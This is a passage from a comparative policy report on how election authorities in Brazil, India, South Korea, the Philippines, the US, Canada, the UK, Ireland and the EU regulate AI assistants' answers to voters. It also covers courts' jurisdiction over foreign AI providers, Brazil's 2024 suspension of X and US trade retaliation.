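| Its rule binds the provider | Yes | No | Doubtful, because its 2024 rules were advisories |
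| The rule concerns the assistant's output | Yes | No, only campaign material and published posts | Yes |
| No general AI law assigns the task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disobedience has consequences for the provider | Yes, but only through a court order | No | Loss of safe harbour at most, and only for an intermediary |

The ECI fails three of the tests, so it regulates AI in campaigns but not AI assistants. On the third test, the government concluded in its November 2025 AI guidelines that India did not need a separate AI law for now.

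The ECI's inaction is partly a choice. It set a deadline for platforms even though it had cited only a voluntary code as the source of its power over them, and it could have written to Google or OpenAI on the same basis. Its view of its role may be one reason it did not. Training slides in Chief Electoral Officer, Delhi's *Media MCMC and Paid News* (2024) state that the "ECI does not regulate media" and describe its task as enforcing existing law on the media. The TSE did not hesitate in the same way, even though its legal basis was weaker.

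### Informal pressure and its price

The main argument for informal pressure is speed. The ministry issued a national advisory about a week after a controversial answer, and a company like Google has good reason to respond because it sells advertising, phone software and payment services in India and needs good relations with the government for all of them. In Brazil, by contrast, assistants were still ranking candidates in most of ITS Rio's test answers four months after a formal ban. An advisory is also easy to correct. The ministry dropped the permission requirement after two weeks, while the same mistake in a statute might have lasted for years.

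But pressure of this kind works only on companies that have something to lose in India. It would have little effect on a small foreign provider and none on a model that a voter has downloaded. It also sets no standard for testing an assistant. Google decided for itself which questions Gemini would refuse, and neither the ministry nor the ECI published a list of acceptable answers.

The legal objection is more serious. The Quint argued that the first advisory went beyond the IT Act and that terms such as "bias" and "unreliable" were too vague. A company can challenge a binding order in court, but if it changes its product after a minister complains, there may be no order to challenge. Voters are in an even worse position, because the decision to withhold answers from them is formally the private company's.

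The government also had a direct stake in the election. The answer that started the dispute was about the prime minister, who was seeking re-election within weeks. On 2 March 2024, the day after the ministry issued its first advisory, the BJP named Chandrasekhar as its candidate for Thiruvananthapuram. The answer attributed its criticism to experts and did not recommend how to vote, so under the narrow reading of Brazil's ban, an assistant could lawfully have given it if the attribution was accurate. No one can know whether the ministry would have reacted as strongly to a similar answer about an opposition leader, and that doubt is itself harmful.

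Giving the job to the ECI would help, but less than it might seem. In March 2023 the Supreme Court of India (2023) ruled that a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice should choose election commissioners until Parliament passed a law on appointments. Parliament's law, passed that December, replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister, giving the government two of the three votes. Tech Policy Press reports wider allegations that the ECI is partisan, and the removal requests in Kerala probably did not reassure its critics.

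Still, a published ECI instruction to every provider would be better than a minister's complaint to one. It would apply to answers about all parties, and a provider or a voter could ask a court to review it under the limits in Mohinder Singh Gill. Enforcement would remain a problem because the ECI cannot fine an AI company. It would have to rely on prosecutors or on officers authorised under the IT Act, and therefore on the same governments whose influence the instruction was meant to limit.

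## Election authorities in other countries

No election authority outside Brazil is known to have made a binding rule on what AI assistants may tell voters. South Korea and the Philippines have binding election rules on AI, but they are aimed at campaigning. In the United States, five state officials got X to change Grok with only a letter. The European Commission, which does not run elections, has the closest equivalent to the TSE's power over providers.

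### Binding rules in South Korea and the Philippines

South Korea's National Election Commission (NEC) used to allow deepfakes in campaigns. Before the 2022 presidential election, when an "AI Yoon Suk-yeol" and a "Chatbot Lee Jae-myung" were both in use, the NEC required only that such videos carry a label and contain no falsehoods or slander, according to the legal newspaper 한국법률일보. In December 2023, the National Assembly tightened the rules by adding article 82-8 to the Public Official Election Act. In the translation by Open Net Korea (2025), a digital rights group, the article forbids campaigning by making, editing, distributing, showing or posting AI-generated sounds, images or videos that are "difficult to distinguish from reality". The ban starts 90 days before election day and applies even to labelled content. The penalty is up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50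 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*.

The article took effect in late January 2024 (Verfassungsblog, 2024), and the NEC found 129 violations between 29 January and 16 February (The Korea Times, 2024). *Deepfakes, real votes* reports that ahead of the local elections of 3 June 2026, the NEC had requested the deletion of 8,832 deepfake-related posts. Authorities had also issued 32 warnings, two criminal complaints and one request for an investigation, or one formal step against a person for about every 250 deletion requests.

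Formal cases are so rare that news reports disagree about which was the first. The Asia Business Daily said it was a complaint from May 2025, while *Deepfakes, real votes* describes a complaint from February 2026 as the first report to the police. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) identifies the first case as two fines of 5 million won each, which the NEC announced in December 2025. Those fines were half the minimum under the ban, so they were probably for breaking a milder rule that requires labels on campaign deepfakes outside the 90-day ban period.

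The ban hardly affects what an assistant tells a voter, because it covers sounds, images and videos but not written recommendations. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a realistic fake of a candidate and posts it to win votes has clearly broken the law. The provider arguably helped to make the fake, but it was not campaigning, and the article applies only to people who are campaigning.

In April 2025, before that year's presidential election, the NEC met internet companies, including Scatter Lab and other chatbot developers. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*, the NEC asked the companies to cooperate with deletion requests and explained the deepfake ban, which a fake violates if there is even a slight chance that voters will mistake it for reality. The NEC is not known to have given any guidance, then or since,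 on how chatbots should answer questions about candidates.

An older part of the same Act might be more useful. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English text, *Public Official Election Act* (2022), shows that in January 2022 the NEC had to set up a commission of up to 11 members to check whether election coverage on news websites was fair. The commission had to order a site to publish a correction if its coverage was unfair. The definition of a news website included other sites that "perform the functions of the press", and an assistant that summarises the day's campaign news arguably does that. But a published correction is a poor remedy for an answer that only one person has read. The NEC would need to order a change in the assistant's behaviour, and the Act does not mention such an order.

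Open Net Korea challenged the deepfake ban before the Constitutional Court on 1 October 2025. No ruling is known. Even if the court upholds the ban, it will be a precedent for criminal penalties on people who make or share campaign deepfakes, not for regulating AI assistants.

In the Philippines, the Commission on Elections (Comelec) wrote its own rules on digital campaigning for the May 2025 elections. Resolution 11064 of September 2024 is based on the Constitution, the Omnibus Election Code and the Fair Elections Act (Comelec, 2024). It allowed candidates to use AI in campaign material only with a clear disclosure that was hard to remove, and it made deepfakes and fake accounts election offences. *No absolute ban of AI from poll campaign* reported that Comelec's chairman, George Garcia, told a senator the commission did not want to ban AI outright because it could be helpful if used properly.

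Daily Guardian's *Comelec to regulate social media, AI in 2025 elections* reports that these rules apply to candidates, parties and campaign teams. The first version also required private individuals to register accounts and websites they used mainly to seek votes, but Comelec exempted them in a November 2024 amendment, according to The Manila Times' *Comelec amends guidelines on use of social media* (2024).

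Comelec had a good legal reason to be careful. In 2013 the Catholic diocese of Bacolod hung a banner on its cathedral that sorted Senate candidates into "Team Life" and "Team Death" by their position on a contraception law. Comelec ordered the diocese to take it down because it exceeded the size limit for campaign posters. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that Comelec had no power to regulate such speech by non-candidates. The banner sorted candidates and made clear which of them deserved a vote, which is roughly what Brazil forbids assistants to do. An AI provider is not a candidate either, but the Court was protecting citizens' speech on a public issue and might give a commercial product less protection.

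The Philippine Constitution also lets Comelec supervise the use of government franchises and permits for communications media during an election. That power works well for broadcasters, which need a franchise, but it would be hard to use against ChatGPT, which does not need one.

Comelec consulted widely before it wrote the resolution. Arizona State University's profile of the Philippines describes a national forum on AI and Comelec's contribution to voluntary guidelines for technology companies. So the commission had considered the companies' role, but it put the duties on campaigns. *Philippines Introduces New Guidelines on AI and Social Media Use*, a blog post by the AI auditing company BABL AI, reports uneven enforcement of those duties and a few formal complaints, mostly about local candidates' bot networks and fake accounts.

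### Requests without legal force in the United States

On 21 July 2024 President Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race. Within hours, Grok was giving users false information that the "ballot deadline" had passed in nine states, including Michigan and Pennsylvania. Parties could still change their candidates for president and vice-president in all nine. Anyone who believed Grok would have concluded that Kamala Harris could not replace Biden on the ballot in some of the most closely contested states.

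Five secretaries of state, the officials who oversee elections in most US states, wrote to Elon Musk on 5 August (Minnesota Secretary of State, 2024). They noted that only paying subscribers to X could use Grok at the time, but that people had shared the false answer in posts that reached millions. They asked X to send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by their national association. ChatGPT already did so under an agreement between OpenAI and the association. The secretaries cited no law and threatened no penalty.

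Later that month, X changed Grok to begin its answers to election questions with a link to Vote.gov, a federal government site, according to ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn*. The secretaries had asked for a different site but welcomed the change and called both sites trustworthy.

The letter achieved less than this sequence suggests. X had corrected the false deadlines on 31 July, five days before the date of the letter, so only the link can be attributed to it. The link did not make Grok's answers more accurate, and users could still make fake images of candidates with Grok. Still, a link has an advantage over a ban on a type of answer, because the software can add the same sentence every time an election comes up, while a model's wording varies between conversations.

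The request was also easy to grant. Nobody could dispute the correct deadlines, the change required almost nothing of X, and the five officials included a Republican, Al Schmidt of Pennsylvania. The officials would have found it much harder to ask X to stop recommending candidates. In *NRA v. Vullo* (May 2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may try to persuade companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. A state official who threatened a company over an assistant's political opinions would probably lose in court.

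No similar letter from election officials to an AI company is known from the 2026 midterm campaign. Officials spoke mostly to voters. Steve Simon of Minnesota, who had signed the letter to Musk, said that voters should get their information from the people who run elections, according to ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026). Kris Warner of West Virginia gave the practical reason that a voter in his state's Harrison County who forgets to name the state could get an answer for the Harrison County in any of seven other states.

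One reason for the lack of letters may be that some companies were already cooperating. According to Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026), OpenAI briefed the national associations of secretaries of state and state election directors on AI's cyber capabilities, and arranged to show voting information from the non-profit Democracy Works. But voluntary cooperation did not make the assistants fully reliable. The advocacy group States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI in late 2025 and early 2026 by asking routine questions about registration, voting places and dates, and checking whether the answers sent voters to their state's official site. Its report *Intelligence Gaps* concludes that the tools are improving but should only supplement official information.

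Members of Congress were more demanding than the officials who run elections. On 13 May, Michael Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, sent six questions to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Meta, Perplexity and X in a letter published by Rep. Lawler's office (2026). They asked whether the companies had audited their models' answers about federal candidates, whether they would publish the results before November, and how quickly they would correct an error that a candidate reported. The companies' replies did not satisfy the two members, who also wrote to the administration, according to a second letter from Rep. Lawler's office.

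Published audits would have been useful, since outside tests are small and the companies have much better data. Lawler and Gottheimer also made a less attractive request, for a written promise that assistants would not give less weight to official campaign and congressional websites. Such sites are a good source for what a candidate promises but a bad one for whether the candidate kept earlier promises. House members face re-election every two years, so they have a personal interest in what assistants say about them. India's technology ministry had the same conflict of interest when it complained about Gemini's answer on Modi, though a ministry has far more power over a company than two members of Congress do.

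Pressure continued until the vote. In June, civil-society groups asked technology executives to prevent the misuse of their services (Verified Voting, *A Call to Tech Companies*, 2026). In October, senior Democrats asked AI developers and social media companies for stronger safeguards against false voting information (DiMolfetta, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*, 2026). None of these requests was binding, and no known change to an assistant resulted from them as directly as the Vote.gov link did from the 2024 letter.

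### Advice and monitoring in Canada and the United Kingdom

Canada's Chief Electoral Officer, Stéphane Perrault, runs federal elections. He cannot impose new duties on AI companies, but he can ask Parliament to do so. Section 535 of the Canada Elections Act provides for him to report on amendments he considers desirable. He used it in November 2024 for Elections Canada's *Protecting Against Threats to the Electoral Process* (2024), which he also sent to a public inquiry into foreign interference.

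Perrault wanted the law to cover deepfakes and require labels on all AI-generated electoral content, according to The Wire Report's *AI researchers call on governments to adopt election safeguards* (2025). He also wanted electoral communications to cite their sources. For an assistant's answer, a citation would be much more useful than a label. If the assistant had to link to Elections Canada whenever it explained how to vote, users could quickly check the answer. But Parliament would first have to decide whether a private answer is an "electoral communication". Brazil has a similar difficulty over whether such an answer is advertising.

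In its *House of Commons Testimony* on Bill C-25, CSDI, a democracy research centre at the University of British Columbia, said that neither Perrault nor the Commissioner of Canada Elections, who enforces the Act, can require the prompt removal of false claims about the electoral process. British Columbia's election agency does have that power. The bill expands the federal prohibitions on such claims. CSDI also warned that people increasingly get civic information from general-use chatbots. In *Governing AI Persuasion*, Hause Lin, who also led the *Nature* experiment on AI persuasion, makes recommendations for regulating chatbots under the Canada Elections Act.

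Ontario's chief electoral officer, Greg Essensa, has asked for the strongest powers of any Canadian official. He wants to be able to order people and companies to remove false or misleading content about the electoral process, with fines of up to C$50,000 a day for organisations that refuse, according to CTV News' *Ontario's chief electoral officer seeks more tools to fight misinformation*. Like other removal powers, this one would not suit an assistant's private answers. It would also exclude recommendations, because it covers only the electoral process.

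The UK Electoral Commission oversees elections and regulates campaign finance, while local returning officers run the vote. The Commission enforces the rule that digital campaign material must show who is behind it, but has no general power over its truthfulness. In April 2026 it began a pilot to detect political deepfakes before the May elections in England, Scotland and Wales. The Commission said the system looks for fake audio and video that could mislead voters about the process or misrepresent candidates. Such a system cannot access private conversations with an assistant.

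The think tank Demos found that 20 per cent of UK adults had used an AI chatbot or AI search service to find information about the May elections, according to Local Government Lawyer. In Scotland, 7 per cent of people told Luxton and colleagues that a chatbot had helped them decide how to vote. The Demos figure is higher partly because its question included AI search and any kind of election information. In the Demos poll, 49 per cent of people did not trust chatbots for information about elections. Demos also tested five services, including ChatGPT, Grok and the companion app Replika, and found inaccuracies, but it tested them on a single day, so its results cannot show whether the services were improving.

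### Removal orders in Ireland

Ireland gave its new election authority stronger powers on paper. The Electoral Reform Act 2022 created An Coimisiún Toghcháin, the Electoral Commission, which has existed since February 2023. Part 4 of the Act deals with online political advertising. According to the law firm A&L Goodbody, Part 5 requires online platforms to notify the commission of disinformation, misinformation and manipulative behaviour. Part 5 also lets the commission order a platform to remove or restrict information if it considers this necessary to protect the fairness or integrity of a vote, and disobeying such an order is a crime.

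Ministers bring the Act into force in stages, so some duties in its text may not yet apply to companies. In June 2024 the responsible minister asked the Cabinet to move Part 5 forward after a delay, according to The Journal's *Electoral Commission to be given new powers to tackle online misinformation*. The Law Reform Commission's *Electoral Reform Act 2022* (2022) records that the government made a commencement order on 1 November, four weeks before that year's general election. There is no known order against an AI provider.

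Part 5 would be a poor fit for an assistant even if every section were in force. It suits cases like the fake news bulletin from October 2025 in which Catherine Connolly, who went on to win the Irish presidency, appeared to withdraw from the race. The bulletin was false, and the platform it was on could delete it. Neither would be true of an assistant's private advice to vote for Connolly.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL, 2022) argues that the power is already too wide because an order can rest solely on the commission's opinion and could cover almost any reasonable political opinion during a campaign. If that is right, the commission might be able to use Part 5 against recommendations, but a court would have good reason to read it more narrowly. Irish platforms must also follow EU law, under which the European Commission does much of the supervision of the largest services.

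### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act puts extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and supervises them. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* describes ChatGPT as the first generative AI service in this tier, the Act's strictest.

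OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must then assess the risks its service poses, including to elections, and take measures against those it finds. Independent auditors check its work. The Commission can fine a company that does too little up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be far more than the R$7.5 million that Meta had to pay in Brazil.

The Act does not forbid voting recommendations. OpenAI could refuse them, or allow them with sources and regular tests for bias, and then defend its choice to the Commission. This approach suits a system whose answers vary, because the company has to reduce a risk and does not break the law with every bad answer. It is also slower and vaguer than Brazil's ban. A voter or candidate who sees ChatGPT recommend someone could not point to a rule it has broken. The Commission's non-binding 2024 guidelines on elections give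 some idea of what it expects. They advise services with generative AI to rely on official sources for voting information and to warn users about possible errors.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission based it on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. But ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation does not appear to separate the two functions, and argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function as a "related system". That would be sensible, because otherwise the same recommendation to the same voter could fall inside or outside the rules depending on whether ChatGPT searched the web first, which the voter may not notice.

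Some other assistants are covered indirectly because they are built into services the Commission had already designated. In May 2024, weeks before the European Parliament election, the Commission threatened to fine Microsoft unless it handed over information about the risks of the generative AI in its search engine Bing, including risks to elections. Grok's replies on X are likewise covered by X's designation. A standalone assistant with fewer than 45 million users in the EU has none of these duties, whereas Brazil's ban applies to providers of any size.

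Researchers may gain the most from the designation. The Act lets approved researchers request internal data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and gives a wider group, including non-profits, access to data already public on the service. Brazil's testers had no internal data and relied on new accounts and a few dozen questions. With internal data, researchers could in principle find out how often French users ask ChatGPT for voting advice and how often they get it. The French presidential election in April 2027 will be an early test, although researchers may not get their data before the vote.

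The Dutch data protection authority tested AI assistants before the Dutch election of 2025. Neither it nor the European Commission is an election authority. National election bodies in the EU can work with both, but do not control them.

### Comparison with the TSE

None of these bodies meets all four tests for a de facto regulator of AI assistants. The table gives the main obstacle for each. South Korea's NEC would also struggle to meet the test on general AI laws, because the country's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

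| Body | Legal source | Who is bound | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's NEC | Public Official Election Act, art. 82-8 | Anyone who campaigns with realistic deepfakes | The ban does not cover an assistant's written answers |
| Philippines' Comelec | Resolution 11064, under the Constitution and election laws | Candidates, parties and campaign teams | Providers have no duties |
| Five US secretaries of state | None cited | Nobody | X was free to ignore the letter |
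| Canada's Chief Electoral Officer | Canada Elections Act, s. 535 | Nobody, until Parliament acts | He can only recommend changes to the law |
| UK Electoral Commission | No specific power over AI content | Nobody, as far as assistants are concerned | Its pilot only detects published deepfakes |
| Ireland's Electoral Commission | Electoral Reform Act 2022, Part 5 | Online platforms | Its orders deal with published information |
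| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Very large services, including ChatGPT from January 2027 | It is not an election authority, and EU legislation assigns it the task |

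## Jurisdiction over foreign AI companies

All seven assistants that ITS Rio tested in Brazil in 2026 belong to foreign companies, six American and one Chinese. Whether Brazil has jurisdiction over them involves three questions: whether Brazilian law applies to an answer that a voter reads in Brazil, whether a Brazilian court can bring the company before it, and whether the court can enforce its order. Even if the law applies and the court can hear the case, it may be unable to enforce its order against the company.

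### Law, court and enforcement

Brazilian law very probably applies when a foreign company's AI assistant makes a recommendation to a voter in Brazil about a Brazilian election. States commonly regulate conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home, and such a recommendation has its main effect in Brazil. The Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law, takes the same approach to personal data by binding foreign companies that offer a service to the Brazilian public, even if they have no office there. That provision covers data, not the content of answers, so it supports applying Brazilian law here but doesn't settle the question.

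Brazil's Civil Procedure Code also lets its courts hear cases about events in Brazil, wherever the defendant is. But the court must formally notify the defendant. If the company has no address in Brazil, the court has to ask the authorities in the company's home country to deliver the papers, which can take months, while the official campaign before the first round lasts seven weeks.

Even when properly served, a Brazilian order has no force abroad unless a foreign court adopts it, and US courts generally refuse to collect other countries' fines. A fine of R$500,000 a day against a company with no money in Brazil would accumulate but go uncollected.

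Brazil blocked access to Rumble, an American video platform, but could not make it comply with court orders. *The Federative Republic of Brazil's Motion to Intervene and to Dismiss* (2026), filed in a US court, lists the orders. On 9 February 2025 Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court told Rumble to suspend a user's account, and the next day he told it to appoint a representative in Brazil. On 21 February, after Rumble failed to show that it had complied, he ordered the telecoms regulator to block the platform. Five justices, including Moraes, unanimously upheld his orders in March. Rumble had already sued Moraes in Florida.

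### An office, a representative and assets

The order to appoint a representative relied on article 1,138 of Brazil's Civil Code, which requires foreign companies authorised to operate in Brazil to keep someone there who can accept court papers. That rule fits a bank or an airline better than a website that anyone can visit without the company seeking authorisation.

The Supreme Federal Court set a clearer duty in June 2025, in the ruling that changed platforms' liability for users' posts. Internet application providers operating in Brazil must keep an office and a representative there and make the representative's contact details easy to find on their sites. The representative must be a company headquartered in Brazil, with full powers to answer to courts and authorities, explain how the service works, carry out orders and pay fines.

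The duty to have an address probably applies to AI providers too, even though the ruling was about posts. An online assistant is an internet application, and the need for an address doesn't depend on who writes the content. However, the duty mostly helps against companies willing to obey it. The ruling set no specific penalty for companies that don't, so a court has to fall back on fines, measures against assets, and blocking.

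The table compares these means for Google, which has had a Brazilian subsidiary for about two decades, and DeepSeek, which has no publicly known subsidiary there.

| Means | Google (Gemini) | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Serving papers | Through the subsidiary in São Paulo | Through the Chinese authorities, unless it names a representative |
| Seizing assets | Bank accounts and advertising income in Brazil | No known assets in Brazil |
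| App stores | Apple could remove Gemini, and Google would have to remove its own app | Apple and Google could remove the app |
| Stopping payments | Would affect paid subscriptions | Little effect, because the chat service is free |
| Network blocking | Possible for Gemini's own site, but Google also builds Gemini into other products | Possible for its site and app, but not for downloaded models |

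Brazilian courts can reach Google on all three questions. Its subsidiary used to argue that only the US parent controlled users' data, but Brazil's Superior Court of Justice rejected this in 2013. In September 2012, police briefly detained the head of Google Brazil on an electoral judge's order because YouTube had not removed videos attacking a mayoral candidate. A local office gives a court people as well as money to act against, which also gives a company a reason to close it.

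A claimant against DeepSeek would first have to check whether the company has any presence in Brazil. The federal company register would show a subsidiary, and DeepSeek's site should name a representative if the company is complying with the 2025 ruling. The trademark register could also help, because foreign applicants need a Brazilian attorney who can accept court papers, though arguably only in trademark disputes. The prosecutors' 2026 letter to DeepSeek is not evidence of a presence, since anyone can write to a company abroad.

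An AI company without a local office may still cooperate with the authorities, though DeepSeek's response varied by country. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it used personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. A few weeks later in South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local representative and suspended new downloads while it dealt with the regulator's privacy concerns. It resumed downloads in April. Brazil has no obvious way to ensure that a foreign company would respond as DeepSeek did in South Korea.

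### How Brazil suspended X

The best-known case of a foreign technology company giving way to Brazil is X, which was suspended there in 2024. The Supreme Federal Court, not the TSE, ordered the suspension, although it overlapped with that year's municipal elections. According to Fortune (2025), Moraes blocked X because it had not named a legal representative in Brazil. The suspension grew out of a longer dispute over his orders to block accounts, most of which belonged to supporters of Jair Bolsonaro.

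- **17 August:** X announced that it was closing its Brazilian office and accused Moraes of threatening to arrest its representative. The service stayed online.
- **28 August:** Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative. The Court published the summons on X itself.
- **29 August:** News broke that he had frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet service that Elon Musk also controlled, to cover X's fines.
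- **30 August:** Moraes ordered internet providers to block X. He also set a fine of R$50,000 a day for anyone who got around the block with a VPN, a service that makes a user appear to be somewhere else. He told Apple and Google to remove X and several VPN apps, but suspended that part within hours.
- **2 September:** A panel of five justices upheld the block.
- **13 September:** The Court had R$18.35 million transferred to the government from X's and Starlink's accounts, then unfroze them.
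- **18 September:** X started to route its traffic through Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, and the block stopped working for many users. X called this inadvertent. Moraes set a fine of R$5 million a day.
- **20 September:** X named a representative, having begun to block the accounts that Moraes had listed.
- **8 October:** Moraes lifted the suspension after X had paid the remaining fines, which brought the total to about R$28.6 million. The first round of the municipal elections had taken place two days earlier.

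Losing the Brazilian market seems to have been the main reason X complied. The fines alone probably did not make it comply. By 13 September the Court had collected most of the money without X's help, and X still had no representative. X complied after almost three weeks without its roughly 20 million Brazilian users, many of whom had joined rival networks. But it also did so within two days of the new fine, so the effects of these pressures cannot be separated.

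The Starlink seizure was the most disputed step, because Starlink and X were separate companies with different shareholders. That objection would be weaker in a case against Grok today, because SpaceX, which runs Starlink, bought the owner of X and Grok in early 2026.

### What blocking an assistant would cost

Technically, Brazil could block ChatGPT much as it blocked X. ChatGPT also uses Cloudflare, so internet providers would need Cloudflare's help to avoid blocking unrelated sites.

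Blocking ChatGPT in Brazil would have very different effects from blocking X. Michelotti and Dourado cite an OpenAI figure of about 140 million ChatGPT messages a day in the country. Moraes lifted the block on X 39 days after ordering it, and at that rate an equally long block on ChatGPT would stop around 5.5 billion messages. If 4 per cent of them had political content, roughly the share that Zu found, the block would stop 24 other messages for every political one. Few of the political messages would be requests for voting advice.

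A block that included OpenAI's API could affect people who have never opened ChatGPT, for example by disabling a shop's customer service or a hospital's software for summarising records. A court could exempt the API, but employees who use the app to write, translate or program would still lose access.

WhatsApp, which many Brazilians use for work, is a closer comparison to an AI assistant than X is. Brazilian judges ordered it blocked several times in 2015 and 2016 because it had not handed over data for criminal investigations. In July 2016 the president of the Supreme Federal Court lifted one of these blocks within hours, finding a nationwide suspension disproportionate. Blocking an assistant over its voting recommendations would invite the same objection, and electoral law may not allow it.

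Blocking an AI assistant might not protect voters much. People who lost ChatGPT could switch the same day to another assistant that also ranked candidates, which makes a block less harmful to users but also less useful to the court. Timing is also a problem. If a court had blocked an assistant on the first day of the 2026 campaign and the provider had taken as long as X did to satisfy the court, the service would have returned only ten days before the first round.

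A court would do better to start with a smaller measure, such as ordering Apple and Google to stop new downloads (DeepSeek itself paused them in South Korea) or barring the provider from selling new subscriptions. Existing users would keep the service, but the company would lose growth every day it failed to comply. Such an order would work poorly against a provider that does not care about growing in Brazil, as would most of the alternatives.

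### The response from the United States

A Brazilian court that acts against an American provider also has to consider how the US government might respond. On 15 July 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation of Brazil under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs against foreign practices that unreasonably burden US commerce. Exactly a year later USTR (2026) announced a 25 per cent tariff on certain Brazilian goods. The trade representative, Jamieson Greer, listed "punishing U.S. technology companies for refusing to censor political speech" first among Brazil's unfair practices.

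According to EY (2026), the tariff covers all Brazilian products except those on two exemption lists and those already subject to certain national-security tariffs. USTR said it was still open to negotiations, but no agreement to lift the tariff is known. The tariff has a firmer legal basis than the 40 per cent surcharge President Trump imposed in July 2025 under emergency powers. The US Supreme Court held in February 2026 that those powers do not authorise tariffs. The current tariff was imposed under Section 301, which does authorise them, although USTR must first hold consultations and invite public comments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 301 Investigation into Brazil's Acts, Policies, and Practices*.

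No one can say how much of the tariff is about speech, because the investigation also covered electronic payments, existing tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. No known US measure cites the ban on voting recommendations, although Diario de Pernambuco described a related TSE rule, on algorithms that favour candidates, as under attack from the United States. The TSE still fined Meta four months after the tariff, but it is unknown whether the tariff made the court more cautious about the amount.

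The US Treasury sanctioned Moraes on 30 July 2025 under the Global Magnitsky programme, which targets corruption and serious human rights abuse, and added his wife in September. It removed both from the list on 12 December 2025, and no later sanctions on a Brazilian judge are known.

In July 2025, the State Department had also revoked the US visas of Moraes and of judges it described as his allies but did not name. Brazilian media reported that these judges included Cármen Lúcia, who presided over the TSE when it adopted the ban on voting recommendations, but not Nunes Marques, who drafted the ban. No public reversal of the visa measures is known.

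The Florida lawsuit is still open, as far as is known. Rumble and Trump Media, which runs the social network Truth Social on Rumble's infrastructure, sued Moraes in a federal court in Tampa on 19 February 2025. They asked the court to declare his orders unenforceable in the United States and later added a claim for damages. They argue that the orders violate the First Amendment and that giving him user data would break the Stored Communications Act, a US privacy law.

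Within a week, Judge Mary Scriven denied emergency relief, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Trump Media & Technology Group Corp. v. De Moraes*. She reasoned that the companies did not have to obey orders they had not been properly served with, and that nobody had tried to enforce the orders in the United States.

The companies then spent months trying to serve Moraes through the Hague Service Convention, the treaty for delivering court papers abroad, until Scriven let them serve him by email in May 2026. In June, Brazil asked to join the case and have it dismissed. On 23 June, Scriven let Brazil join, declined for the time being to enter a default against Moraes, and put off the question of dismissal (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2026). *Trump Media and Rumble Refuse to Drop Their US Lawsuit* (Lopez, 2026) reports that the companies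 opposed dismissal in July. No ruling on dismissal is known.

A win for the companies would protect them from Moraes's orders in the United States, but it would not unblock Rumble in Brazil or stop a Brazilian court from seizing assets there. If Brazil wins on immunity, the US court will not have decided whether the orders were censorship.

### Extraterritorial censorship or electoral sovereignty

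The companies say that Moraes's orders suspended accounts even for viewers in the United States, letting a Brazilian judge decide what Americans may read. They also object to the secrecy of the orders, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump Media battles Brazilian government in novel censorship case* (2026). The first objection is serious when a takedown is worldwide, but it has less force against a July 2025 order in which Moraes told Rumble to block another account only within Brazil or pay R$100,000 a day. But that order also demanded the user's data, and a company cannot limit a data handover to one country.

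Brazil replies that Moraes acted as a judge under Brazilian law, so the case is really against Brazil, which is immune from such suits. JURIST's *Trump media companies sue Brazil justice involved in Bolsonaro coup investigation* (2025) reports the companies' response that he acted outside his authority and cannot claim immunity. Brazil also invokes the act of state doctrine, under which US courts do not judge the validity of a foreign government's official acts on its own territory. The doctrine fits the blocking of Rumble in Brazil much better than an order to remove an account worldwide.

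President Lula made the sovereignty argument more simply in July 2025, when he said that all companies, Brazilian or foreign, must follow Brazilian law to operate in Brazil. That principle does not make every election rule a good one, but the United States would find it hard to reject outright for elections. US law forbids most foreigners to spend money supporting or opposing candidates in US elections, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in 2012. A foreign company's assistant that tells Brazilians how to vote is not spending money on a campaign, but it raises a similar concern about foreign influence.

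The ban on voting recommendations is easier to defend against the charge of extraterritorial censorship than a worldwide takedown. An assistant writes a new answer for each user, so it can refuse to recommend a candidate to a user in São Paulo and still recommend one to a user in Chicago. The charge would become more plausible if a provider found separate behaviour for Brazil too difficult to maintain, as João Victor Archegas warned it might, and changed the assistant everywhere. US companies have a reason to avoid that, because in August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned more than a dozen of them, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, that censoring Americans to comply with foreign laws might break US consumer protection law.

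### Limiting answers by location

A provider can limit a rule to Brazil by checking each user's location, usually through the IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and roughly indicates where it is. This works for most people, but an American tourist in Rio would get the restricted answers and a Brazilian on holiday in Lisbon would not. A voter in Brazil can also avoid the restriction by using a VPN, although the provider may still know that the account has a Brazilian phone number or payment card.

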